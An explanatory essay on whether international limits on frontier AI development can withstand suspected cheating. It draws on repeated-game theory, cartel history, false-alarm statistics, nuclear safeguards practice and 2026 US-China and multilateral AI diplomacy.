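# Can limits on AI among many states survive suspected cheating?

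## What a restraint agreement needs, and where AI diplomacy stands

In a restraint agreement, each state limits its AI development on condition that the others do too. The limit might be a cap on the computing power used to train one model, or a halt to training above some level of ability. People who propose limits mostly want them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, because they fear misuse, accidents and humans losing control of the systems. No court can hold a great power to such an agreement, so the members have to enforce it on each other while seeing only part of what happens in each other's data centres.

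Arms control treaties and price-fixing cartels have much the same structure, and economists and political scientists have long used the theory of repeated games to study both. AI limits are a hard case because so many states might take part. Two states might tolerate an occasional suspicion, but with ten or fifty there are more states to suspect, it is harder to tell which one cheated, and a response to one suspect could end restraint by all. Whether that worry is right depends on what goes wrong as states join, which is easier to see if we start with two.

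### The game with two states

Each year, states A and B each either restrain their AI development or carry on. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in invented units.

| | B restrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A develops** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by developing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B develops. The same is true for B. So both develop and get 1 each, though both would have preferred to restrain and get 3 each.

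Repeating the game every year can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each state restrains itself for as long as the other does, and responds to a breach by developing AI in every later year. A breach is any actual violation of the agreed limits, detected or not, but assume for now that the other side always finds out by the end of the year. The cheater gets 5 instead of 3 in the year of the breach, a gain of 2. In every later year it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each year.

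Whether those later losses outweigh the gain depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a government values next year's payoff relative to this year's. The losses add up to 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ), which equals the gain of 2 when δ is 1/2. A government would therefore keep the agreement if it valued next year at 60% of this year, but break it at 40%. In general, the threshold for δ is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the yearly loss when restraint ends. If the gain rose from 2 to 6, δ would have to be at least 3/4.

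Game theorists use the name folk theorems for results of this kind, which give conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation without outside enforcement. The theorems do not guarantee cooperation. Two states that both develop AI forever are also in a stable position, since neither gains by restraining alone, and the theorems do not show how they would move from there to the better outcome.

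AI may raise the threshold, partly because breaches may be slow to detect. If a breach takes two years to discover, the cheater collects the gain twice before the others respond, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.71. If it takes three years, δ must be at least about 0.79.

The bigger problem is that a cheater might win outright. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Let w be the chance that one year's head start turns into a lead nobody can undo, so that the cheater keeps collecting 5 every year. Restraint then requires δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/2. If w is one half or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, and the agreement fails even between two states. Whether restraint can hold therefore depends heavily on how fast a lead in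 AI compounds, which is a factual question outside game theory.

This reasoning does not depend on trust. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that each side of a possible safety pact needs enough confidence that the other is constrained, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could supply that confidence where trust is missing. It is difficult to determine how much confidence is enough.

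### When the evidence misleads

Governments have to infer breaches from signals, meaning any evidence about compliance, such as an inspection result, power-use data or an intelligence report. Under imperfect monitoring, signals are related to what states do but do not prove it. A false alarm is a signal of breach from a state that is complying. For example, a data centre that draws a suspicious amount of power may only be serving customers with an old model. A banned training run could also go unnoticed if engineers spread it over several ordinary-looking sites. The detection probability is the chance that an actual breach produces an alarm within a given period.

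Suppose there is a 50% chance of detecting cheating each year, and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when both states comply. After any alarm, both states develop AI permanently. Each state is 2 a year better off while the agreement lasts, but the agreement has only a 95% chance of surviving each year even if both comply, so its expected benefits are worth 2/(1 − 0.95δ) in total. A cheater gains 2 immediately but raises the chance that the agreement ends before next year from 5% to 50%. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 0.45δ times the total value of the benefits is at least 2. This requires δ to be at least about 0.71, compared with 0.5 under perfect monitoring.

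Two governments with a δ of 0.9 easily meet that threshold, and neither ever cheats. Their agreement still ends by mistake after twenty years on average, with about a 40% chance that it ends within the first ten.

If the threat works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false, and both governments can work this out. They have to carry out the threat anyway, because ignoring alarms would remove the penalty for cheating. They could demand stronger evidence before acting, but then they would also miss more real breaches. If a stricter standard cut false alarms to 1% a year and the detection probability to 20%, the agreement would last a hundred years on average with both complying, but the discount factor δ needed to make them comply would rise to about 0.85. A milder punishment would also do less harm to an innocent state, as long as a cheater still lost more from it than it gained by cheating.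 Neither adjustment eliminates mistaken punishments while keeping the deterrent.

All of this assumed a public signal, one that all parties see and know the others see, so both states understand why restraint has ended. But much real evidence about weapons programmes, and presumably about AI programmes, is a private signal, which one party holds and the others cannot see or check. If A's spies report a secret training run and A resumes development, a compliant B sees an unprovoked breach and responds to that. If A does not act on the report, reasoning that B had no motive to cheat and the report is probably wrong, B can learn that private alarms have no consequences. Washington has already accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and Beijing has answered that the United States is trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.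 Under a restraint agreement, an exchange like that would leave each government to decide alone whether the deal was over.

### What more members change

The claim that large agreements are fragile bundles together four things, and they need not move together.

The temptation to cheat depends on what a state could gain and lose by it. A state that secretly develops AI while nine rivals hold back may gain more than it would against one rival. It may also lose less, if the other nine would keep restraining each other after catching it. These effects depend on who joins, because a tenth member with no advanced chips or AI laboratories hardly changes what anyone stands to gain.

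As more states join an agreement, false alarms increase even if no state is more tempted to cheat, because inspectors and intelligence agencies have more states to watch and each can look guilty by accident.

Attribution means establishing which party committed a breach, and it is much harder with three members than with two. Suppose an unlicensed model with a forbidden ability appears on the internet. With two members, A knows that it did not train the model, so if a member did, it was B. With three, A can rule out only itself, and a guilty C can join A in accusing B. Some signals avoid this problem. For example, an inspector who finds illegal hardware in a hall knows whose hall it is. Violations on rented computing power are harder to attribute, because the chips may be in one country, their owner in a second and the user in a third.

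In a two-state agreement, the injured party can decide alone how to respond to suspected cheating. In a larger one, the members have to agree on how strong the evidence must be, who acts, and who bears the burden of acting, and each would rather another member did it. If they can agree on a suspect, they can try targeted punishment, which falls mainly on the suspected state, for example by cutting off its chip supply. If they cannot, they can either do nothing or use collective punishment, which falls on all parties, for example when everyone resumes development. Collective punishment is how suspicion of one member leads to unravelling, the collapse of the whole agreement.

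Restraint agreements can fail in different ways, and each needs a different remedy. Better sensors reduce false alarms but do little to help five governments agree on sanctions. Proving beyond doubt who cheated won't deter a state if the gain from cheating is so large that it would accept being caught.

### Diplomacy as of December 2026

No international agreement limiting frontier AI development is in force. The United States and China are talking to each other about incidents. Separately, a larger group of mostly middle-sized states is asking for common standards and some kind of international institution.

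The bilateral track began in May, when Trump visited China and the two presidents agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*,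 2026).

Few details of the channel are public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Even a well-run channel would carry only the warnings each government chose to send about its own accidents. Those warnings would be useful for avoiding a panic, but they would be weak evidence of compliance, since a cheater would not report itself. There is also no agreed limit to comply with yet. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), an account of Bessent's November speech in New York, describes a dialogue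 that includes exchanges on model testing and on serious incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development".

Trump opposes global regulation of AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his summit with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that when the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump still rejected global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but no specific limits are known.

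The most concrete result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would be hard to check, and a rule about who may order a strike does not limit the training of frontier models.

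Chips are the most contentious issue between the two governments, and cutting off access to them is one way the US could punish cheating. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few. A punishment deters only if the punisher holds it back while the other side complies. Washington already imposes much of this punishment for competitive reasons, so it would probably have to offer China better chips before it could threaten to take them away. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

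On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It was signed by 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and by the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, the two states whose restraint would matter most, have not signed.

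The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Verification by a common body would produce public signals, and a standing duty to convene would at least give members a forum to debate a response. The signatories have therefore named two parts that a large restraint agreement would need, but they have not proposed the restraint itself. Press accounts sometimes overstate the statement's demands. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a call for binding oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the statement.

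Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions, as the UN climate convention did, and leaves most of the hard commitments for later. Balakrishnan did not expect those commitments to include a halt. He said it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models, which in the game's terms means he thinks the temptation is too high.

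Two later appeals had the same scope. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) committed participants in a 9 November meeting in Paris to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries for a globally inclusive framework on AI risks within a year.

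An inclusive agreement would be hard to reach because there is already a rival grouping. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. A treaty that punished suspected cheats by cutting off their chips would need the consent of governments that already object to chip cut-offs when no one has accused them of cheating.

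## What cartels show about the number of members

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low, although each could earn more for a while by breaking the agreement. Its members are in much the same position as states A and B. Economists have studied cartels for over a century, so there are records of how many members cartels had and what ended them. The usual theory is that cartels weaken as they gain members. The records support that theory less than one might expect, partly because of which cartels were recorded.

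### Why economists expect large cartels to fail

Suppose n firms with equal costs sell the same product, and each can see what the others charge. Together they can earn a monopoly profit of M a year, or M/n each. A firm that undercuts the rest by a cent wins every customer and earns almost M that year. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so nobody makes a profit again. The cheater therefore gains M − M/n once and loses M/n in every later year. As with the two states, the threshold for the discount factor δ is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the yearly loss. That sum is M, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n.

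Each new member reduces what an honest firm earns, while the cheater's prize is still the whole market.

The effect is milder when firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. A cheater that produces more lowers the price of its own goods, so it cannot capture the full monopoly profit. The punishment is also weaker, because firms still earn some profit when they compete, but the smaller temptation matters more when there are many firms. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, δ must be at least (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

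| Number of firms | Lowest δ, firms set prices | Lowest δ, firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A cartel of any size can hold if its members are patient enough, because neither threshold ever reaches 1. With a δ of 0.9, a price-setting cartel could have up to ten members and a quantity-setting cartel up to 33.

Firms in crowded markets also have more reason to want a cartel. *On Collusion and the Number of Firms* (Coleff and Rubbini, 2025), a preliminary paper, gives an example with firms that choose how much to produce. With two firms, collusion raises each one's profit from 16 to 18. With eleven, competition leaves each firm a profit of only 1, and collusion raises it to 3.27. The gain per firm is largest with about four firms, but as a percentage of competitive profit it keeps growing as the number of firms rises. More members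 can therefore make an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep.

### Stigler and the secret discount

These thresholds assume that everyone sees a price cut immediately. In many industries, a seller can offer a large customer a secret discount and deny it later. The customer also has reason to keep quiet, because the discount may soon disappear if rivals hear about it.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that the difficulty of policing secret discounts determines how well a cartel works. A secret discount only pays if it wins business, so the other members can look for signs of it in their own sales. But customers also switch sellers for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem of telling these apart to a game of dice. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when chance would give about 15, may just be unlucky, but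 one who loses 400 out of 1,000 would probably conclude that the die is unfair.

Stigler worked out how much business a cheater could take before its rivals noticed. In his model, a seller suspects a rival if the seller loses unusually many customers and that rival picks up unusually many of them. He defined "unusually many" as one standard deviation above the average, and chance alone would produce both events about 10% of the time.

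Suppose there are 100 buyers, and 90% of them return to their usual seller in each round of sales. If there are two sellers, a cheater can raise its sales by 4.2% without arousing suspicion. If there are ten, it can take 5.4% from each of nine rivals, or about 50% in total. The total grows mainly because the cheater has more rivals to take sales from, since the amount it can take from each barely changes.

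Some of that increase arises because the same 100 buyers are spread over more sellers, which leaves each seller with less data. But a cheater's gain still rises with the number of sellers when the number of buyers grows in proportion. With 20 buyers per seller, Stigler's figures imply that a cheater can gain about 7% when there are two sellers and about 32% when there are ten. If the number of sellers stays at ten, going from 100 buyers to 400 cuts the undetected gain from each rival from 5.4% to 2.4%.

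Sellers can also pool their sales records. If the nine honest firms in the 100-buyer example do this, the cheater's hidden gain falls from about 50% to 29%. But as Stigler himself pointed out, one of the firms supplying the records may be the cheater. He also predicted that collusion would work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then sees every price.

Edward Green and Robert Porter later turned Stigler's problem into a model in which price wars break out even though nobody has cheated.

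### How real cartels end

Stigler studied 345 American radio stations in counties with between one and 13 stations. Advertising rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations. But the stations were not known to be colluding, so this is weak evidence about what keeps cartels together.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, estimated how various features of a cartel changed its risk of breaking up in a given year. They studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels had two to 35 members, with an average of 7.4, and lasted 8.1 years on average.

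The number of members had no detectable effect on a cartel's risk of breakup, and the paper reports that every earlier study comparing the duration of many cartels had found the same. But this result is imprecise because it rests on only 32 cartels that did not end through intervention by the authorities. The central estimate is a 6% *lower* risk of breakup for each extra member, but the margin of error also includes a risk about 6% higher. Over ten extra members, that would compound to an increase of around 80%. So the data do not support the claim that large cartels are more fragile, but they cannot rule out a substantial effect.

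The table shows the main cause of death for each cartel.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation or complaint from outside | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member confessed in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Competition from firms outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was the main cause of breakup in only six of the 81 cases. Cheating itself was much more common, but many cartels continued for years despite it. Members often let small violations pass or punished them lightly.

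The amnesty cases are harder to interpret, because a member may confess once the cartel is no longer worth keeping. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in the feed additive methionine and the chemical methylglucamine. It told the European Commission about the methionine cartel, which a large outside competitor had already made nearly useless, but not about the methylglucamine cartel, which controlled the whole world market and was still profitable.

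Several things other than size did predict breakup. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their quota had about one-seventh the risk of collapsing from within. Cartels with active help from a trade association had about one-fifth the risk. The risk was more than three times as high if one member could not cover its interest payments. This fits the theory, since a firm near bankruptcy cares little about profits five years away.

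Cartels that actually punished suspected cheats had about four times the risk of breaking up, though this doesn't show that punishment caused the breakups. Levenstein and Suslow think the cartels that punished often had deeper disagreements about prices and shares, and nearly all cartels in the sample relied on at least the threat of retaliation. Still, successful cartels seem to have spent more effort on preventing and settling disputes than on carrying out threats.

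*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The average cartel had 4.9 members and lasted a little over six years. The true average size is probably higher, because prosecutors often charged a trade association without listing its members.

Cartels in other samples were larger. *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited* (Garrod and Olczak, 2016) reports a median of between six and ten members per cartel across several twentieth-century American samples, and a median of five among cases that the European Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006. These medians are higher than we would expect if cartels could survive only among three or four similar firms, as competition authorities have often assumed.

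The evidence on which industries form cartels is mixed. One study that Levenstein and Suslow describe compared 125 American industries that set up legal export cartels between 1918 and 1965 with 125 that did not. Industries where a few firms dominated were less likely to form one. But a study of American farmers, whom the law allows to coordinate output and prices, found the opposite.

### The cartels nobody finds

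All these figures come from cartels that someone discovered or that had no need to hide. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates are that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. Undiscovered cartels might be quite different. A cartel of two firms has fewer people who could reveal it, so small cartels may be under-represented. Very short-lived cartels may also end before anyone notices them, which would make the average life look too long.

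Data on cartels leave out industries in which a cartel was hopeless. Suppose that groups of fifteen firms usually fail to reach an agreement, and the few that succeed have some unusual advantage, such as a strong trade association or one dominant member. Those few might last as long as a typical cartel of four. A researcher would find no link between size and duration, even though size had prevented most large cartels from forming. Similarly, if a treaty limiting AI held for decades with 40 members, that wouldn't show that 40 randomly chosen states could have sustained one.

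Some firms collude so easily that they don't need a cartel. Two similar firms may both keep prices high just by watching each other, without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal. Garrod and Olczak built a model in which firms choose between tacit collusion and an illegal cartel. Tacit collusion occasionally breaks down into price wars, while a cartel avoids them by sharing sales figures but risks fines. Firms in a market with a few equal competitors gain least from the cartel, because they already do well without it. So the easiest cases of collusion would be missing from court records.

 

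Legal cartels offer a partial check because prosecutors did not choose those samples. Garrod and Olczak note that these cartels also fail to fit the rule that cartels belong in markets with a few similar firms, so hidden small cartels cannot be the whole explanation. Tacit collusion could be the whole explanation, and some evidence supports it. When the European Commission has intervened in mergers because it feared tacit collusion, the merger would almost always have left just two similar firms. Laboratory markets show much the same limit when sellers cannot talk. The number of members may matter much more for groups that cooperate without talking than for groups that can meet and organise.

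### From firms to states

The 1 − 1/n threshold depends on firms dividing a fixed sum, but states that restrain AI may not be dividing anything. If restraint lowers the risk of a disaster that would hit everyone, each member gets the whole benefit, however many others there are. If ten states each have the payoffs of the two-state game, the threshold for δ is still 1/2.

The gain from cheating might instead grow with the number of members. If a head start is worth 2 units for each rival left behind, cheating on nine rivals gains 18, and δ must be at least 0.9. A price-setting cartel of ten has the same threshold, and the two thresholds match for any number of members. The cartel result therefore applies to the extent that a cheater gains from getting ahead of everyone, and it applies poorly if Washington and Beijing mostly care about getting ahead of each other.

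The gain from cheating could matter far more than the number of members. A firm that cuts its price can gain at most one period's monopoly profit before the others respond. If a secret AI breakthrough were worth twenty times the yearly loss from ending restraint, two states would need a discount factor (δ) of about 0.95 to keep restraint going, the same as a price-setting cartel of 21 firms.

A breakthrough is also hard to undo. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy vitamins from the others at the end of the year. A state could delete a forbidden model, but its engineers would still know how they had built it. Many cartels survived by tolerating small violations, but an AI agreement could therefore safely tolerate only breaches that cannot produce a decisive lead. Stigler thought weakly policed cartels had to set prices only slightly above the competitive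 level, so that members had little to gain by cheating. That approach may transfer better to AI. A looser cap on training would also reduce the temptation to cheat, but it would provide less safety.

The simple formulas assume equal members, but states are unequal. Lambson (1985), in *Aggregate Efficiency, Market Demand, and the Sustainability of Collusion*, showed that a large cartel can survive if its members are unequal. If all firms have the same constant costs, collusion eventually fails as their number grows. But in one of his examples, two low-cost firms share a market with an unlimited number of high-cost ones, and collusion survives at any δ above about 0.62 because the high-cost firms could never produce enough to threaten it. An agreement between two AI powers and many states with little computing power might resemble that example.

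Inequality among members also makes collusion harder to sustain. In the model in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017), the smallest firm's cheating is the hardest to detect because it barely changes anyone else's sales. The largest firm is the hardest to punish because it still does well when collusion ends. For AI, the difficulty of punishing the largest member looks more serious. A government that expected to win an open race would lose little if restraint collapsed, and adding small members would not change that.

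Stigler's method of detecting cheating in cartels has no close equivalent for AI. A firm that secretly cuts its price has to take customers from its rivals, who notice the loss. A secret training run takes nothing from other states until the state that ran it uses or sells the model. Before then, they would have to look for chips, electricity use or leaks from engineers. There may also be only a few large training runs a year to judge from, which would make cheating harder to distinguish from chance.

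States do have one large advantage over illegal cartels, because no court forbids them to communicate. Illegal cartels avoid direct payments between members because these leave a trail for prosecutors. Governments can openly sign a treaty, publish data, pay compensation and employ inspectors. Stigler noted that legal cartels widely inspected output and used payments between members who missed their quotas, and he considered this the ideal way to enforce an agreement. The authorities, or members confessing to them, ended 66 of the 81 international cartels, and an AI agreement would face no such authority.

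Even with open communication, governments would have different aims from firms. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels such as OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, out of their sample because they also pursue economic stability and political influence. Governments limiting AI would have military aims as well, and a firm's reasons for staying in a vitamin cartel are a poor guide to those aims.

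Competition from non-members ended slightly more of the 81 cartels than cheating did. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up after Chinese producers outside it increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. A small AI agreement would have fewer members to suspect of cheating, but it would leave more states free to do what the members had given up.

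## How false alarms add up as states join

Suppose every member of an agreement complies, and each has a 2% chance a year of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. All the members see each alarm and know which one state it concerns.

Each state has a 0.98 chance of getting through the year without a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm among N states is 1 − 0.98^N. That is about 4% for two states, 18% for ten, 45% for 30 and 98% for 190, the number of states for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 2024. These safeguards check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. With 190 members there would be nearly four false alarms in an average year. If any alarm ended the agreement, as in the two-state game, it would last about 25 years on average with two members and about two years with 30.

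### The price of a stricter standard

To see how many more breaches a stricter standard would miss, suppose inspectors reduce each state's evidence for the year to a single score. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for compliant states and 3 for cheating states. A score above a set cut-off triggers an alarm.

A cut-off of about 2.05 gives each compliant state a 2% chance of a false alarm, and 83% of cheats score above it. The table shows what happens if the members raise the cut-off until the total chance of a false alarm is back at 4%, the level for two states.

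| Members | Chance of any false alarm, at 2% per state | Rate per state that holds the total at 4% | Breaches detected at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.4% | 64% |
| 30 | 45% | 0.13% | 50% |
| 190 | 98% | 0.02% | 30% |

With 190 members, the cut-off is about 3.5, above the average cheating state's score, so 70% of breaches go unnoticed in any one year. If each year's errors are independent, a state that cheats for three years has a 66% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Repeated checks help little, though, if a state needs only one secret training run.

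Better evidence would also solve the problem. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 4% and the detection probability at 83% with 190 members, the two averages would have to be about 4.5 standard deviations apart instead of 3. If inspectors can average independent measurements, they need only 2.2 times as many per state to achieve this.

But averaging reduces only random errors. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes these from systematic errors, which stay constant over a series of measurements. If a meter always reads 5% too high, the average of a thousand readings will also be 5% too high.

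### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose there are 190 members, one of them is cheating, and each innocent state has a 2% chance of a false alarm over a year. On average, the 189 innocent states produce 3.78 false alarms a year and the cheat produces 0.83 real ones, so only about 18% of alarms are real.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is pd/(pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that a state is cheating before anyone looks at the evidence, d is the detection probability and f is the false-alarm rate. Here p is 1/190, or about 0.53%. An alarm makes cheating about 34 times as likely, which raises the chance to about 18%, so the state is still probably innocent.

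The stricter standard for 190 members makes alarms much more credible. The innocent states would produce 0.04 false alarms a year and the cheat would produce 0.30 real ones, so 88% of alarms would be real. But most cheats would never set off an alarm.

Growing from two members to 190 produces more false alarms, but under Bayes' rule each alarm is just as credible as before unless the new members are less likely to cheat. A state with no advanced chips might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of cheating, and an alarm about it would then be real only 0.4% of the time. If other evidence had already put the chance of cheating at 50%, the same alarm would be real 98% of the time. So members should weigh the same signal differently depending on which state it concerns. Governments may find it hard to write a treaty under which identical evidence counts for more against China than against Iceland.

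### What changes the sum

The errors would probably not be independent. One faulty software update could set off alarms in every member state at once. If all false alarms came from faults like that, 190 members would see alarms in only one year out of 50, but all of them would be accused in that year. The average would still be 3.8 false alarms a year. If half of each state's risk came from a shared source, the chance of any alarm among 30 members would be 27% instead of 45%.

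Members would probably recognise 190 simultaneous alarms as a fault. An error that recurs in one place is more dangerous. A compliant state with an unusual data centre might set off the alarm every year, and five alarms in a row look like overwhelming evidence of cheating, even if the same error caused all five.

The number of false alarms also depends on what inspectors monitor, which is usually individual sites. In 2024 the IAEA checked over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or about seven per state. If each location had a 2% chance of a false alarm a year, there would be about 26 a year instead of four.

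AI data centres could be even more numerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. It also cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, a size that fits in a shipping container. With evidence as good as in the example, holding the total false-alarm risk at 4% would cut the detection probability at each site to between 16% and 25% if the limits covered every site above 10 megawatts, and to 7% or less if they covered every site above 0.1 megawatts.

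Two states with 600 large data centres between them would therefore have more chances of a false alarm than 50 states with three each. This considerably weakens the argument against a large membership on the grounds that it would cause more false alarms. A new member with two data centres adds very little to the total risk, which grows much more if the limit is lowered until it covers small sites.

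Follow-up inspections help even more. Suppose an alarm only triggers an inspection, and inspectors clear 99% of the innocent states they visit and confirm 90% of the real breaches they investigate. An innocent state then has a 2% chance of an alarm each year and a 1% chance of not being cleared afterward, so its chance of a false finding is 0.02% a year. For 190 members, the chance of at least one false finding in a year is again about 4%, but the members now catch 75% of breaches, compared with 30% under the single strict cut-off. If one member is cheating, about 95% of findings are correct. Inspectors would need to make only four or five of these visits a year.

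Checking in two stages works because inspectors do the more demanding check only where the simpler one has raised a suspicion. It fails if they repeat the original measurement and its mistake. Inspectors must also arrive before the evidence is gone, and a slow investigation gives a cheater more time to benefit from cheating.

### How nuclear regimes handle false alarms

The IAEA plans its checks around the same two errors. Plants that process nuclear material in bulk measure what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and the amounts rarely match exactly. Inspectors then test whether measurement error could explain the difference. According to the IAEA, they generally set the false-alarm probability in advance at a small value, such as 1%, to limit how many false leads they have to investigate. Even at 1%, a hundred independent tests have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

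The IAEA commonly plans its sampling to give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a theft. The number of items to check is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in store, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty to get enough for a bomb. For example, if there are 100 containers and the thief needs five, inspectors must check five containers for a 20% chance of detection, 13 for 50% and 37 for 90%. The 30% chance in the 190-state example is low but within the range the IAEA uses. A state that wants a bomb also has to complete several steps, which gives inspectors more than one chance to catch it.

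These are planning targets, so they do not show how often the IAEA has suspected an innocent state. An advisory group proposed the first set in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

The IAEA also goes through several stages between suspecting a state and accusing it. Inspectors first record an issue that needs clarification and assess whether it is a possible anomaly, meaning an unusual condition that might result from diverted material. A broken seal on a container, for example, does not prove that anyone removed anything, so inspectors measure the contents again. If the operator's records disagree with each other, the IAEA looks for an innocent explanation before it considers whether material is missing. A state cannot safely avoid this process by keeping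 inspectors out, because the IAEA also lists denial of access as a possible anomaly.

The CTBTO, the organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty, has many more suspicions to sort through. Its sensors record earthquakes, mine blasts and anything else that shakes the ground. Computers produce three lists of events, after two, six and twelve hours. Analysts then correct the third list and publish a reviewed bulletin, usually within four to six days. Finally, software tries to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, using measures such as depth.

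Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give the results for a quarter of a century of screening. The reviewed bulletin for 2024 contained 34,849 events:

| Result of screening | Share of events in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Screened out as natural or non-nuclear | 29.9% |
| Too small to consider | 37.7% |
| Not enough data | 18.0% |
| Not screened out | 14.4% |

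The last row amounts to about 5,000 events in a year without a known nuclear test. The software had failed to show that they were natural, but nobody treated them as 5,000 suspected explosions, and governments make the final judgement. Across 2012 to 2024, the share of events not screened out was smaller at higher magnitudes, at about 20% just above magnitude 4 and about 5% among the strongest.

The CTBTO leaves this many events unresolved because it would rather keep thousands of earthquakes on the list than remove one explosion. Villagrán and colleagues note that it stopped using one screening criterion because it might have removed an explosion.

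A firm accusation would need much more than a screening result, because nuclear explosions are rare among the events screened. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes a test of an early version of the system on over 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997. Only a handful were nuclear explosions, while a screen that wrongly flagged one earthquake in a thousand would have produced about 30 false suspects.

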